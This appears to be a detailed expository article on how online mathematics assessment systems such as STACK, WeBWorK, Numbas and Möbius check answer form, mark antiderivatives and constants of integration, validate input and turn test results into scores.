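The Expanded test also wrongly accepts the unexpanded answer (a−x)^6000, presumably because Maxima doesn't try to expand such a large power. STACK's developers list this as a failure but comment that no teacher would set the question.

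### What "factored" means

Whether an expression is fully factored depends on which numbers the factors may contain. STACK's documentation illustrates this with x⁸ + 16x⁴ + 48, which equals (x⁴+4)(x⁴+12). If any factorization is acceptable, the student can leave the answer in that form.

Over the integers, x⁴ + 4 factors further. Adding and subtracting 4x² turns it into (x²+2)² − (2x)², a difference of two squares, which gives (x²+2x+2)(x²−2x+2). The same method works on x⁴ + 12, but it needs roots:

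x⁴ + 12 = (x² + 2√3)² − 4√3·x² = (x² + 2∜3·x + 2√3)(x² − 2∜3·x + 2√3)

The polynomial therefore has several complete factorizations:

- Over the integers or the rational numbers, it is (x²+2x+2)(x²−2x+2)(x⁴+12).
- Over the real numbers, x⁴ + 12 also splits, which makes four quadratic factors.
- Over the complex numbers, it splits into eight linear factors. Four of them are x ± 1 ± i, and the other four are x ± ∜3(1 ± i).

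There is also a case between the first and the last. If the factors may contain i but no roots, x⁴ + 4 splits into four linear factors and x⁴ + 12 stays whole. (STACK's documentation misprints some of the constant terms in this example.)

FacForm works over the rational numbers, so it should reject (x⁴+4)(x⁴+12) and accept the version with three factors. It probably accepts the longer versions too, since in the test results it accepts both x² − 2 and (x−√2)(x+√2) when the teacher's answer is x² − 2, and (x−i)(x+i) for x² + 1. The test therefore sets a minimum amount of factoring. If a question asks students to factor x² − 2 over the real numbers, a student who copies out x² − 2 passes FacForm, so the author needs a further check, such as whether every factor is linear.

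FacForm is slightly stricter about common factors than its definition suggests. Over the rational numbers, 2x − 2 counts as irreducible because 2 is only a constant multiplier. But teachers usually want 2(x − 1), and FacForm rejects 2x − 2 with a message to take out a common factor. It does not require whole numbers inside the brackets, though. When the teacher's answer is 24x − 6, it accepts 24(x − 1/4), although the teacher may have wanted 6(4x − 1).

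The test also requires each factor to be a polynomial. Otherwise a student could write x² − 4x + 4 as x(x − 4 + 4/x), a product that most teachers wouldn't accept. FacForm isn't suitable for factoring whole numbers, since it accepts 6 as the factored form of 6. STACK's documentation recommends EqualComAss for those questions.

### Changing the rules of arithmetic in WeBWorK

WeBWorK problem writers often control the form of an answer by disabling functions or operations. In Boshuck's problem, for example, students had to simplify cos(arcsin(a/x)), where a was a random whole number. The correct answer is √(x²−a²)/|x|. Boshuck disabled the trigonometric functions in students' answers so that nobody could get the mark by retyping the question.

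Disabling an operation works only if the correct answer doesn't need it. Yoshiwara, in *Specifying occurrences of character in answer*, describes an exercise where this fails. Students had to simplify −x^(1/3)/x^(5/3) using only positive exponents, so the expected answer was −1/x^(4/3). The original expression, the expected answer and the unwanted answer −x^(−4/3) all contain a minus sign, a division and a power. Yoshiwara could have asked for the coefficient and the exponent in separate boxes, but that would have told students where to put the power, which was part of what the exercise tested.

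He remembered that another homework system, MyOpenMath, allowed character counting, and he considered doing the same. Requiring exactly one minus sign, two slashes and no decimal point would reject the original expression, which has three slashes, and −x^(−4/3), which has two minus signs. But it would accept the unreduced −1/x^(8/6). Yoshiwara had also seen MyOpenMath reject answers that it should probably have accepted.

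Alex Jordan suggested using "bizarro arithmetic" to make WeBWorK's comparison at random points sensitive to form. The technique, documented in WeBWorK's *bizarroArithmetic.pl*, temporarily changes what the arithmetic operations mean, so that two expressions that are ordinarily equal can have different values if they are written differently.

The simplest version of the idea uses cubes. Suppose a + b means the cube root of a³ + b³. Then a + b still equals b + a, because the order of the cubes doesn't matter. Grouping doesn't matter either, since (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) are both the cube root of a³ + b³ + c³. But x + x becomes the cube root of 2x³, which is about 1.26x, so it differs from 2x at every test point except 0.

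The table applies this rule to "expand (x+1)²" at x = 2. Multiplication and powers keep their usual meaning.

| Answer | Ordinary value | Value with the new addition |
|---|---|---|
| x² + 2x + 1 | 9 | 5.05 |
| 2x + x² + 1 | 9 | 5.05 |
| x² + x + x + 1 | 9 | 4.33 |
| (x+1)² | 9 | 4.33 |

If x² + 2x + 1 is the stored answer, the test accepts the reordered version and rejects the other two. The last two rows have the same value because the new addition still obeys the distributive law, so multiplying out the brackets doesn't change the value, although collecting x + x into 2x does. If the stored answer were (x+1)², this version of the test would wrongly accept x² + x + x + 1 as factored.

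For a factoring question, the author can change multiplication instead. Cubing doesn't work here, because the cube root of a³·b³ is just ab. WeBWorK's documentation suggests f(x) = x³ + 3x. If g is the inverse of f, the new sum of a and b is f(g(a) + g(b)), and the new product is f(g(a)·g(b)). Under this rule, 2·3 and 3·2 are both about 1.58. The function is odd, meaning f(−x) = −f(x), so minus signs work as usual.

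The documented procedure has two stages:

1. WeBWorK compares the student's answer with the teacher's using ordinary arithmetic. If they differ, the answer is wrong.
2. WeBWorK switches on the changed operations, deletes the values it has stored for the test points, and compares the answers again. If they now differ, the student sees a message that the answer is equivalent to the correct one but not in the expected form.

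In the documentation's example, the teacher's answer is 2x² and WeBWorK changes only the meaning of division. It rejects 2x⁴/x² and (4/2)x² because both contain a division that the student should have carried out. The idea began with division. In *Packaging some code*, Jordan posted an early version by Davide Cervone that replaced a/b with a/(b³(2 + sin b)), and used it to make students reduce 2x/6 to x/3, which WeBWorK's settings for fractions couldn't do.

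According to WeBWorK, one of its ready-made contexts changes only multiplication and division. If the teacher stores (x+1)(x+2) as the answer, the context accepts (2+x)(x+1) and rejects x² + 3x + 2. If the teacher stores x² + 3x + 2, it does the reverse. Unlike FacForm, this method compares the form of the student's answer with that of the stored one, so the teacher has to store the answer in the right form. It is also less tolerant. If the stored answer is (x+1)², the context rejects (x+1)(x+1) unless the teacher changes its settings, whereas FacForm accepts (1−x)(1−x) for (x−1)² without adjustment.

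### Which operations to change

An author has to change only one side of the identity that students are supposed to use. In Yoshiwara's exercise, that identity is x⁻⁴ = 1/x⁴, which connects powers with division. Jordan first suggested changing powers, then corrected this to division. At x = 5, both expressions normally equal 0.0016. Changing division leaves x⁻⁴ at 0.0016 but gives 1/x⁴ a different value, so the test can distinguish them.

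Jordan expected the check to still accept 1/((x⁻⁴)⁻¹), even though it breaks the instruction to use positive exponents. The check applies ordinary arithmetic to powers, so (x⁻⁴)⁻¹ becomes x⁴, leaving the same single division as in the correct answer. He suggested adding another comparison that changes only the rules for powers.

Jordan said that changing both operations at once should defeat the purpose, because the new operations are consistent with each other and x⁻¹ would equal 1/x again. But Yoshiwara found that the test rejected −x^(−4/3) only when he changed both. For Jordan, the test rejected it both when division alone was changed and when both operations were, and Jordan couldn't explain the second result. The choice of f may explain it. With f(x) = x³ + 3x, g(1) is about 0.32, so 1/x becomes f(0.32/g(x)), while the true reciprocal in the new arithmetic would be f(1/g(x)). Jordan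 advised Yoshiwara not to rely on this behaviour, because a later correction to the code could break his problems.

Bizarro arithmetic is powerful but easy to set up wrongly. Yoshiwara's first attempt produced the message "can't generate enough valid points" for every answer, because he had stored the correct answer before redefining the operations. In *bizarroArithmetic*, Balogh found a library problem that didn't accept correct answers containing a plus sign, because its author had redefined two versions of "+" that don't exist in WeBWorK. Authors who use this technique should test several correct forms as well as the incorrect ones, as Jordan recommended.

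### Patterns and ready-made checks

People who write questions in Numbas can describe the required form as a pattern. *Pattern-matching mathematical expressions* compares the method to regular expressions, which programmers use to search text, except that it works on the parse tree instead of the typed characters. For example, `$v^$n` stands for any variable raised to any number. The pattern can also name parts of the expression so that the software can pick them out. If a student's answer doesn't match the pattern, Numbas applies a penalty.

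Patterns work better than restricting the characters that a student types. The Numbas question *complete the square and find solutions* checks the value at five points and also requires the answer to contain ")^2" but not "x^2". It accepts (x+3)^2 − 4 and rejects x^2 + 6x + 5. However, (x)^2 + 6x + 5 appears to satisfy both character rules without completing the square, and (x+3)(x+3) − 4 fails because it doesn't contain ")^2". A pattern for "a square plus a number" could reject (x)^2 + 6x + 5, because brackets around a single x don't change the parse tree.

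Similar problems arose in a question on prime factors. BillFoster (2012), in *string restrictions and pattern matching*, called the string rules an "awful business" and wanted a way to require that each prime appear in the answer.

Writing a pattern can also be difficult. Joubert (2026), in *Pattern Matching for Polynomial with Coefficient*, tried to write one for a high-school activity that would recognize a number or single term multiplied by a polynomial in brackets. The pattern was a long string of nested symbols for optional signs, numbers, variables and exponents. A teacher would have to test such a pattern carefully, because a missing case produces a false negative for every student who writes a correct answer in that form.

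Learnosity, a commercial assessment platform, offers ready-made checks instead. Its *Polynomial forms* describes three, named "is expanded", "is factorized" and "is simplified". None of them needs a sample answer, so none tests the value, and question authors normally combine them with a check called "symbolically equal to". For "expand (x+1)²", an author would store x² + 2x + 1 as the sample answer and select both "symbolically equal to" and "is expanded".

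This arrangement is easier to use than a pattern but gives the author less control. It also carries the same risk as STACK's Expanded. An author who selects "is factorized" but forgets the equivalence check will accept any factored polynomial. STACK's FacForm avoids this risk because it always checks equivalence.

### Answers that leave the work to the software

A student can sometimes get the software to do the exercise by typing a command, such as the one for derivatives or integrals. Suppose a student is asked to integrate x·eˣ and types int(x*exp(x),x). STACK's *Maxima background* explains that int is another name for Maxima's integrate command. If nothing prevents the student from using it, Maxima can work out the integral, and the equivalence test then compares Maxima's result with the teacher's answer. For "expand (x+1)²", a student might type expand((x+1)^2), and a test of form might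 also accept the result after Maxima carries out the command.

STACK's main defence is to reject such answers during validation. STACK's *Inputs* describes a list of forbidden words that the author can set for each answer box. STACK treats any response that contains one of them as invalid. Authors can forbid whole groups of commands with a single name:

- BASIC-CALCULUS covers int, diff and other calculus commands.
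- BASIC-ALGEBRA covers simplify, factor, expand and solve.
- BASIC-TRIG covers the trigonometric and hyperbolic functions and their inverses.

Authors can also forbid individual symbols. If the question is "what is 2·3?", the author has to forbid the multiplication sign, or a student could answer 2*3. STACK automatically forbids the names of the variables used to write the question. Otherwise a student who guessed that the author had stored the answer as "ta" could type that and be marked correct.

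The list works by simple text matching, so it is better at blocking commands than at enforcing a form. If an author forbids "x^2" to stop students from returning an unfactored quadratic, a student can still type x*x.

Forbidden words don't help if the unfinished answer contains no command, as when a student gives SysEquiv an unsolved system of equations. In one example from STACK's *SysEquiv*, the teacher's answer is a = 1, b = 2, c = 3, and the test accepts this system:

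- 3a + b − c = 2
- a − b + 2c = 5
- b + c = 5

The test returns true for both the solved and unsolved versions of the system. Only for the solved version does STACK add a note for the teacher that the system is completely solved.

If the question asks students to solve the system, the question's author can provide a separate numerical input box for each unknown. STACK then rejects any response that contains a variable, so a student can't enter the original equations. SysEquiv is better suited to questions that ask students to turn a word problem into equations, because a correct system is the complete answer and the student has no equations to copy.

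### When a form check is fair

The main objection to form checks is that they can penalize sound mathematics. A student who writes 1/√3 instead of √3/3 has the right number but fails LowestTerms. Removing roots from denominators was useful when people divided by hand, since dividing √3 by 3 is easier than dividing 1 by a long decimal. In a question about the sides of a triangle, leaving the root in the denominator doesn't show that a student misunderstands triangles. SingleFrac's rejection of 2·(1/n) is even harder to defend, unless the question was about combining fractions.

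But sometimes the form is what the student is meant to learn. Yoshiwara, for example, wanted students to recognize that a negative exponent means a reciprocal. The right form can also make the next step of a problem easier. Splitting 1/((n−1)(n+1)) into partial fractions makes it easy to integrate, and writing x² − 2x + 2 as (x−1)² + 1 shows that its smallest value is 1. In such cases, a student who gives an equivalent answer in the wrong form hasn't done the exercise.

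When the form is only a convention, the question author can enforce it through validation. STACK has one setting that treats fractions not in lowest terms as invalid and another that treats all decimals as invalid. The student sees the problem before the answer is marked and can correct it without losing marks. STACK's developers strongly recommend the decimal setting when a question needs an exact answer, because there is no way to tell whether a student who typed 0.33 meant 1/3.

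Validation is less suitable when the question tests the form itself, because the validation message reveals part of the answer. If a question asks students to reduce 6/8, a message that 6/8 isn't in lowest terms lets a student who forgot to reduce it try again for full marks. This may be fine for practice but not in an examination. The question author could instead accept the answer as valid, test its form, and give partial credit for the correct value.

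The instruction should also state which form the test requires. "Write your answers with positive exponents only" is clear, but "simplify" often isn't. If two students are told to simplify (x+1)(x+2), one could reasonably multiply it out and the other leave it alone, and a form test would mark one of them wrong even though the question didn't specify a form.

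## Antiderivatives and other questions with many correct answers

The indefinite integral of x² is x³/3 + c, where c can be any constant. For example, x³/3, x³/3 + 1 and x³/3 − 7 all have the derivative x². Comparing a student's answer with a single stored expression can fail just because the student used a different letter for the constant. In STACK's *Authoring quick start 3*, a tutorial for question authors, AlgEquiv rejects a correct integral because one answer uses c and the other uses C. SubstEquiv would accept the new letter but still reject x³/3 + c + 1.

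Differentiation is easier to mark because every correct answer has the same value. STACK's Diff test accepts any answer that is algebraically equivalent to the teacher's, and it gives feedback to students who seem to have integrated by mistake. The test can't distinguish the two operations for eˣ, which is its own derivative and (apart from the constant) its own integral. STACK's *Calculus answer tests* advises question authors that they may need to turn off the feedback in such cases.

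### How STACK's Int test works

STACK's original test for indefinite integrals is called Int. It works roughly as follows:

1. STACK differentiates the teacher's answer to find out what the student had to integrate, because the test doesn't receive the question.
2. It differentiates the student's answer and compares the two derivatives. If they differ, it rejects the answer and shows the student both.
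3. It looks for an arbitrary constant in the student's answer.
4. It checks whether the student has used absolute values inside logarithms in the way the teacher did.

STACK's *Int*, the list of recorded results for this test, includes these cases for the integral of x², with x³/3 as the teacher's answer:

- Int rejects x³/3 and tells the student to add a constant of integration.
- Int rejects x³/3 + 1 and explains that the constant should be arbitrary, not a number.
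- Int accepts x³/3 + c.
- Int rejects x³/3 + c² because of its "strange constant of integration".

Int is right to reject x³/3 + c² if c is a real number, because c² is never negative and the answer therefore leaves out x³/3 − 1. Int accepts −c, 3c and c + 1 as constants, and each can take any real value. But it rejects c³, which can also take any real value.

Int can also accept an answer that leaves out some of the antiderivatives. When the teacher's answer is arctan x, it accepts arctan((ax+1)/(a−x)), apparently because changing a shifts the function by a constant. But an arctangent always lies between −π/2 and π/2, so no value of a gives arctan x + 5.

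Letters in the question cause more trouble. Suppose students have to integrate xᵏ, and the teacher's answer is x^(k+1)/(k+1). Int accepts (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k+1), which has no constant of integration, presumably because it treats the k in −1/(k+1) as one. If the student adds the missing + c, and the teacher's answer has one too, Int rejects the answer for its strange constant. STACK's developers list both results as failures of the test.

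Step 1 can also produce confusing feedback. One of the recorded questions asks for the integral of x·e^(5x+7). When STACK differentiates the teacher's answer, it gets the same function written as a sum of two fractions. A student who makes a mistake is then told that this sum is the expression they "were asked to integrate". Question authors can avoid this by giving Int the original expression as an option.

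### A constant hidden in a logarithm

Suppose students must integrate 1/(2x+6). A student who substitutes u = 2x + 6 gets ln|2x+6|/2 + c. A student who first takes out the factor 1/2 gets ln|x+3|/2 + c. Because ln|2x+6| = ln|x+3| + ln 2, the two expressions differ by (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. Since c can be any constant, both students are right.

If the teacher's answer is the first version, Int rejects the second. The student sees a message saying that the derivative is correct but the answer differs from the correct one "in a significant way", and advising them to ask the teacher. Int does accept some answers that differ from the teacher's by a constant, such as 2√t − 10·ln(√t−5) + c for 2(√t−5) − 10·ln(√t−5) + c, where the difference is 10. The problem seems to arise when the number is inside a logarithm.

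An author can fix this with the FORMAL option, which makes Int accept any answer whose derivative matches. But Int then also accepts ln|x+3|/2 with no constant of integration, so the author has to choose between rejecting a correct answer and accepting an incomplete one. In the recorded results with FORMAL switched on, answers that get full marks still carry the message about a significant difference.

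Another option, NOCONST, allows answers without a constant of integration but doesn't solve this problem. With NOCONST alone, Int accepts x³/3 for the integral of x² but still rejects ln|x+3|/2, a rejection that STACK's developers record as a failure.

### Should ln x count as the integral of 1/x?

Many textbooks give the integral of 1/x as ln|x| + c, while others write ln x + c. Int accepts either version if the teacher's stored answer is ln x + c, but rejects ln x + c if the stored answer is ln|x| + c. A student can therefore get full marks for ln x + c on one question and nothing for it on another.

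Int also requires students to use absolute values consistently when an answer has several logarithms. If the teacher's answer is ln(x−3) + ln(x+3), Int accepts absolute values in both terms or in neither, but rejects ln|x−3| + ln(x+3) + c.

The mathematical case for the absolute value is that 1/x is defined for negative x, where ln x isn't a real number, and ln|x| has the derivative 1/x on both sides of zero. However, *reader survey logx c* (2012), a post on the mathematics blog n-Category Café, argues that ln|x| + c is also wrong if read in the obvious way. Because 1/x is undefined at zero, the constant can be different on each side. For example, the function that equals ln x + 1 for positive x and ln(−x) for negative x has the derivative 1/x everywhere except zero, but no single value of c in ln|x| + c gives that function.

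Complex numbers don't settle the matter in favour of ln|x|. STACK's *Author FAQ* explains that Maxima returns log(x) by default because log|x| is not valid in the complex plane. A later post on the same blog, *logx c revisited* (2025), shows that ln|x| + c doesn't match any complex antiderivative of 1/x on a connected region that includes both halves of the real line. So the convention of writing ln|x| + c is also slightly incomplete, even though a teacher may enforce it by rejecting ln x + c as incomplete.

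This is a good argument for letting teachers decide, as Int does. In a physics course where x is a length, ln x is a good answer. The stored answer is reasonable evidence of what a course taught, and using it means question authors don't have to learn another setting. The rule also never penalizes a student for using absolute values consistently.

But authors may not realize that they have made this choice. STACK changes Maxima's default so that the integrate command adds absolute values. An author who types ln(x) + c gets the lenient test, while one who has Maxima calculate the integral gets the strict one. Other programs have their own conventions. Bùi (2023), in *Integral result differ from Wolfram|Alpha*, asked why the algebra system Sage returned an integral without the absolute value in his textbook's answer. One reply explained that the textbook was concerned only with real numbers.

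Int also seems to check for absolute value signs rather than compare domains. When the teacher's answer is ln|x−3|/6 − ln|x+3|/6, it accepts −arcoth(x/3)/3 + c, where arcoth is the inverse hyperbolic cotangent. But arcoth(x/3) isn't real between −3 and 3, so the student's answer omits an interval that the teacher's covers. Int rejects ln(kx) when the teacher's answer is ln|x| + c, even though ln(kx) is valid for negative x if k is negative.

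Requiring absolute values everywhere would also be wrong. According to a 2020 WeBWorK bug report, *The answer demanded, and the solution displayed, are not the most general*, library problems on the integral of 1/t usually reject ln t. The report proposes adding an absolute value in a problem whose stored answer is (ln t − 8.1)¹⁰/10 + C. The derivative of that answer is (ln t − 8.1)⁹/t, so the integrand presumably contained ln t and was defined only for positive t. If so, the change would have made WeBWorK reject answers from most students who correctly left out the absolute value.

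Int's rule is a sensible default if the question makes the convention clear, for example by stating that x > 0. If it doesn't, an author who stores ln|x| + c should consider whether ln x + c deserves no marks.

### One test for each property

STACK's developers describe Int as "already rather overloaded" and acknowledge that its complexity can lead to unexpected results. In version 4.9.0 they added two simpler tests, Antidiff and AddConst. (Moodle's *STACK 4.9.1* (2025) dates the next release to April 1, 2025.) Antidiff checks only whether the student's answer has the same derivative as the teacher's, while AddConst checks only for an added arbitrary constant. A question author can use one after the other in a potential response tree and decide how many marks each is worth.

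The table compares the three tests with their default settings. The results come from the list for Int and from STACK's *Antidiff* and *AddConst*, except the one with an asterisk, which follows from AddConst's definition.

| Student's answer | Teacher's answer | Int | Antidiff | AddConst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³/3 | x³/3 | no | yes | no |
| x³/3 − c | x³/3 | yes | yes | no |
| x³/3 + 3c | x³/3 | yes | yes | no |
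| x³/3 + c² | x³/3 | no | yes | no |
| x³/3 + c³ | x³/3 | no | yes | no |
| ln\|x+3\|/2 + c | ln\|2x+6\|/2 + c | no | yes | yes |
| ln x + c | ln\|x\| + c | no | yes | yes* |
| 4x·cos(x⁵⁰/π) + c | x·cos(x¹²/π) + c | no | no | yes |

Together, the new tests solve the problem with ln|x+3|/2. The version with + c passes both, while the version without it passes Antidiff but fails AddConst. The author can now accept a different form of the logarithm without also accepting a missing constant.

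Neither test is enough by itself. AddConst accepts the wrong integral in the last row because it doesn't check the rest of the answer. Antidiff accepts x³/3 + c² because the derivative of c² with respect to x is zero.

Using both tests also creates some new false negatives. By default, AddConst accepts only a plain + c, so it rejects −c and 3c, which Int accepts. The NONSTRICT option allows any added term that contains only the extra letter. This covers 3c and c³, but by that definition it should also accept c², even though adding c² leaves out part of the family of antiderivatives.

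Authors must also give AddConst a list of every other letter in the question. With only x on the list, it rejects x^(k+1)/(k+1) + c because it counts k as a second constant. With both x and k on the list, it accepts the answer. This takes more work than using Int, but it lets AddConst distinguish the k in the question from a constant of integration, which Int fails to do.

An author who requires ln|x| also has to add a separate check, because Antidiff ignores the difference.

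### The constant of integration in WeBWorK and Möbius

WeBWorK distinguishes questions that ask for one antiderivative from those that ask for all of them. WeBWorK's *Formulas up to additive constants* uses cos x as its example. If the question asks for "an antiderivative", the question writer can use a setting that accepts sin x and sin x + 5 but rejects sin x + C, which isn't a specific function. If it asks for "the most general antiderivative", the question writer uses the FormulaUpToConstant checker, which requires the constant and accepts either sin x + C or sin x + k.

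FormulaUpToConstant compares values at test points and allows the two formulas to differ by an unknown constant. It should accept ln|x+3|/2 + C when the correct answer is ln|2x+6|/2 + C, because the two differ only by (ln 2)/2. According to WeBWorK's *parserFormulaUpToConstant.pl*, students can use any single letter for the constant, and the checker gives hints if the constant is missing or the answer isn't linear in it.

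The hints can confuse students. Louis, a WeBWorK forum user, reported that a wrong formula with no constant of integration produced the message "Note: there is always more than one possibility". The message drew attention to the constant, although the main error was in the formula.

The checker's result also depends on which letters the question's author declared as variables. In *Absolute Value in Logarithmic Functions Student Answers*, Lorton asked why WeBWorK accepted ln|x+√(x²−a²)| + C but rejected ln|x/a+√(x²/a²−1)| + C. For positive a, these differ by ln a. She regarded a as a constant but had declared it as a variable, so WeBWorK gave it different values and the difference varied. Davide Cervone suggested declaring a as a constant equal to √(1/e), a value students were unlikely to type.

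Test points can cause problems too. In *interesting formulauptoconstant feature/bug*, LaRose describes a library problem in which a common wrong answer had a power of x in a denominator, and one test point was very close to zero. When a student wrote that answer with + C, WeBWorK displayed a warning that something might be wrong with the question, but with + c it marked the answer incorrect without a warning. Cervone explained that WeBWorK treated the c as an additional variable, which changed the random test points.

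The University of Waterloo's simplest advice for Möbius is to tell students to use a capital C. This avoids mismatches over the letter, but a direct comparison would still reject ln|x+3|/2 + C when the stored answer is ln|2x+6|/2 + C. The instruction also reminds students to include a constant, which may be part of what the question is testing. Lorton's wording, "Use a capital C for any needed constant", reveals a little less.

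Möbius also has a question type that, according to DigitalEd's *Author a formula that matches responses to within +C sub-type*, treats two answers as equivalent if they differ by a constant. This should handle the logarithms correctly. But the stored answer in DigitalEd's example has no constant of integration, so a student who leaves it out would apparently get full marks.

### Checking a property instead of a stored answer

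Software can mark an integration question without a stored integral by differentiating the student's answer and comparing the result with the function in the question. Int and Antidiff come close to this, but they get that function from the teacher's answer, so an error in the stored integral would still make them reject correct responses. A STACK author can avoid this by doing the differentiation in the question's code and using AlgEquiv to compare the result with the original function.

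Differentiating can also make the comparison easier. AlgEquiv and Int both fail to match ln|x²−9| with ln|x−3| + ln|x+3|, but Antidiff succeeds. The derivatives are 2x/(x²−9) and 1/(x−3) + 1/(x+3), which contain no logarithms or absolute values, and Maxima can always decide whether two such fractions are equal.

Comparing derivatives can also save question writers work. In one part of Numbas' *Indefinite Integrals Q6 2019 (custom feedback)*, students integrate x² − 6 + x/2 and get feedback on common mistakes. The question lists seven wrong integrals twice each, once with + C and once without. Comparing derivatives would have required only one entry for each mistake, plus a separate check for the constant.

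Ximera, Ohio State University's platform for interactive mathematics courses, has a checker that uses derivatives to test both the antiderivative and its constant. It differentiates the student's and the author's answers with respect to x, then with respect to C and most other letters. The derivative of x³/3 + C with respect to C is 1, while for x³/3 it is 0, so the checker rejects an answer without the constant. It accepts x³/3 + C + 5 because adding 5 changes neither derivative. However, it rejects x³/3 + k, so students have to use the author's letter.

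The same approach works for differential equations, where the constant often isn't a separate term. In *Constants and General Solutions to ODEs*, Danielson tried to use FormulaUpToConstant for a solution of the form y = −1/(axⁿ⁺¹/(n+1) + C). WeBWorK returned an error because the formula isn't linear in C, and Cervone replied that the checker was only meant for antiderivatives. But this y satisfies y′ = axⁿy², so a question author could substitute the student's answer into that equation and check that the two sides are equal.

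Substitution alone would also accept y = 0, which satisfies the equation but isn't the general solution, so the question's author would need to check for an arbitrary constant too. WeBWorK's *Answer up to a Constant Multiple* addresses a similar problem. The code for its sample question first rejects 0, then accepts any other constant multiple of (x+1)(x−2).

An answer can also have the required property when the student hasn't done all the work. For example, int(x^2,x) has the derivative x², so the question's author still has to forbid the integration command. Substituting x = 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution, but not that the student has found all the solutions.

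Comparing derivatives can also fail to detect a jump in a function. When the teacher's answer is arctan(2x−3), both Int and Antidiff accept arctan((x−2)/(x−1)), with + c added for Int. The derivatives match wherever both are defined, but the student's function jumps by π at x = 1. Using it to calculate the definite integral from 0 to 2 would give about −1.11, although the function being integrated is positive everywhere and the correct value is about 2.03. An author who wants an antiderivative that works across the whole interval could also check one definite integral that crosses the jump.

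## From test result to mark: invalid input, failed tests and disputed grades

An answer test can only judge an expression that the software can read. As Sangwin explains in *Running an Online Mathematics Examination with STACK*, STACK separates validation from assessment so that students don't lose marks for typing errors.

The separation also makes the results easier to interpret. If unreadable responses were marked wrong, a teacher who saw that 30% of a class had failed a question couldn't tell whether the students needed help with factoring or with typing their answers.

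### How STACK validates a response

STACK normally asks a student to submit each answer twice. According to STACK's *Potential response trees*, the first submission is only for validation, and the second makes the answer available for marking. In between, STACK displays the expression in ordinary notation. A student who left out the brackets in 1/(2x) can add them before losing any marks, but only if they look at the display and notice the mistake.

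STACK's *Feedback* lists the states an answer box can be in: empty, changed since the last attempt, invalid, valid but not scored, or ready to be scored. STACK runs a potential response tree only when every box the tree uses is ready to be scored. Suppose a question has one box for each root of a quadratic, and a single tree checks both roots together. A missing bracket in one box then delays the mark for both. If each box has its own tree, STACK can still mark the other box.

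Question authors can turn off the second submission, which makes sense for multiple choice because there is no typing to check. They can also hide the displayed expression, but STACK always shows validation errors.

STACK's developers would like validity to depend only on syntax, so that a response valid in one question is valid in all of them, but they admit that in practice it also depends on the question. A question author can make decimals invalid in one question and allow them in the next, and some symbols change meaning with context, such as i, which can be the square root of −1 or a unit vector.

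### What an answer test returns

The table shows the four outputs of an answer test for two of STACK's recorded test cases. In one, FacForm receives 2(x+1) when the teacher's answer is 2x − 2. In the other, Expanded receives 1/0.

| Output | FacForm, given 2(x+1) | Expanded, given 1/0 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | none | division by zero |
| Result | false | fail |
| Feedback | the answer is factored but not equivalent to the correct one | the test did not run correctly, and the student should alert the teacher |
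| Note | ATFacForm_isfactored. ATFacForm_notalgequiv. | ATExpanded_STACKERROR_SAns. |

The note in the last column ends in SAns if the problem was in the student's answer, TAns if it was in the teacher's answer and Opt if it was in the test's option. FacForm's recorded cases include a division by zero in each of the three. An error in the teacher's answer is the most serious for a class, because it affects every student who gets that version of the question.

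The result "fail" distinguishes a software failure from a student's mistake. If a test could only return true or false, a crash would have to count as one or the other. If it counted as false, a student with a correct answer would get zero, with no sign that the test had crashed.

However, the nodes of a potential response tree have branches only for true and false, not for "fail". If an error occurs while the tree runs, STACK stops it, shows the student an error message and records RUNTIME_ERROR in the response summary. Authors who expect a calculation might cause an error can put it in the "feedback variables", code that STACK runs before the tree. STACK flags an error there separately and doesn't stop the tree.

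"Fail" also doesn't cover cases where AlgEquiv returns false only because Maxima had no more rules to apply, so the student gets no warning when a false negative is most likely.

### A tree for a factoring question

Suppose a question asks students to factor 2x² − 6x completely, and the teacher's answer is 2x(x−3). An author who wants to give half the marks for the value and half for the form could use two nodes:

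1. Node 1 uses AlgEquiv to compare the student's answer with 2x(x−3). If the result is false, the score is 0 and the tree ends. If it is true, the score is 0.5 and the tree goes on to node 2.
2. Node 2 uses FacForm to check whether the answer is factored. If the result is true, the tree adds 0.5. If it is false, the tree adds nothing and tells the student to take out the remaining factor.

FacForm normally checks the value as well as the form, but node 1 has already checked the value. STACK's tutorial for authors therefore suggests giving FacForm the student's answer as both the student's answer and the teacher's.

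| Student's answer | Node 1 (value) | Node 2 (form) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x(x−3) | true | true | 1 |
| x(2x−6) | true | false | 0.5 |
| 2x² − 6x | true | false | 0.5 |
| 2x(x+3) | false | not reached | 0 |

The third row shows a flaw in this design. A student who copies out the question gets half marks, the same as a student who has taken out one of the two common factors. The author could add a third node after "false" at node 2 that uses EqualComAss to compare the answer with 2x² − 6x and resets the score to 0 if they match. The author could instead give no marks at node 1, but then x(2x−6) would also get 0.

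An example for Wolfram's AssessmentTree function runs the checks in the opposite order. The first node checks for the factored form (x−1)(x+1). If that check fails, a second node gives 0.5 for an equivalent answer in another form. The example seems to have the same flaw, since x² − 1 would also get 0.5.

The order of the nodes affects the feedback too. If the author used FacForm alone, a student who typed 2x(x+3) would learn that the answer was factored but had the wrong value. In the two-node tree, that answer never reaches FacForm, so the author has to write a message at node 1 or add another form check to its "false" branch.

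A form check doesn't have to affect the score. In STACK's tutorial, students find an integral whose natural form is factored. The second node doesn't change the score and only provides feedback to students who expanded their answer, saying that they didn't need to. This is a good choice when the author isn't sure that the form test is reliable, because an error then can't change the student's score. Even in the half-and-half tree, a wrong result from FacForm can change the score by only 0.5.

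Each branch can set the score, add to it or subtract from it. If the total is outside the range 0 to 1, STACK moves it to the nearer end. It then multiplies the score by the number of marks the tree is worth and adds up the marks from all the trees in the question.

### Penalties for further attempts

In practice exercises, students can usually try again. By default, STACK deducts 0.1 for each earlier attempt that was valid, different from the others and not completely correct. The student keeps the highest mark reached, so another attempt can never lower it.

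For example, a student might answer the factoring question three times:

- x(2x−6) scores 0.5, and the mark is 0.5.
- 2x(x+3) scores 0, and the student keeps 0.5.
- 2x(x−3) scores 1, and the mark is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

This scheme deducts no marks for an unreadable response or for submitting the same wrong answer again. But after ten different wrong answers, a correct one earns no marks, which discourages guessing.

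STACK's developers illustrate the scheme with a student who leaves out the constant of integration. The first attempt scores 0 with a penalty of 0.1, and after reading the feedback the student adds the constant and gets 0.9. They acknowledge that some of their colleagues would rather give partial credit for the first attempt. The developers prefer the penalty when students are practising, because they have found it encourages students to read the feedback and try again, though they give no figures. They think partial credit is more suitable in an examination without feedback or further attempts.

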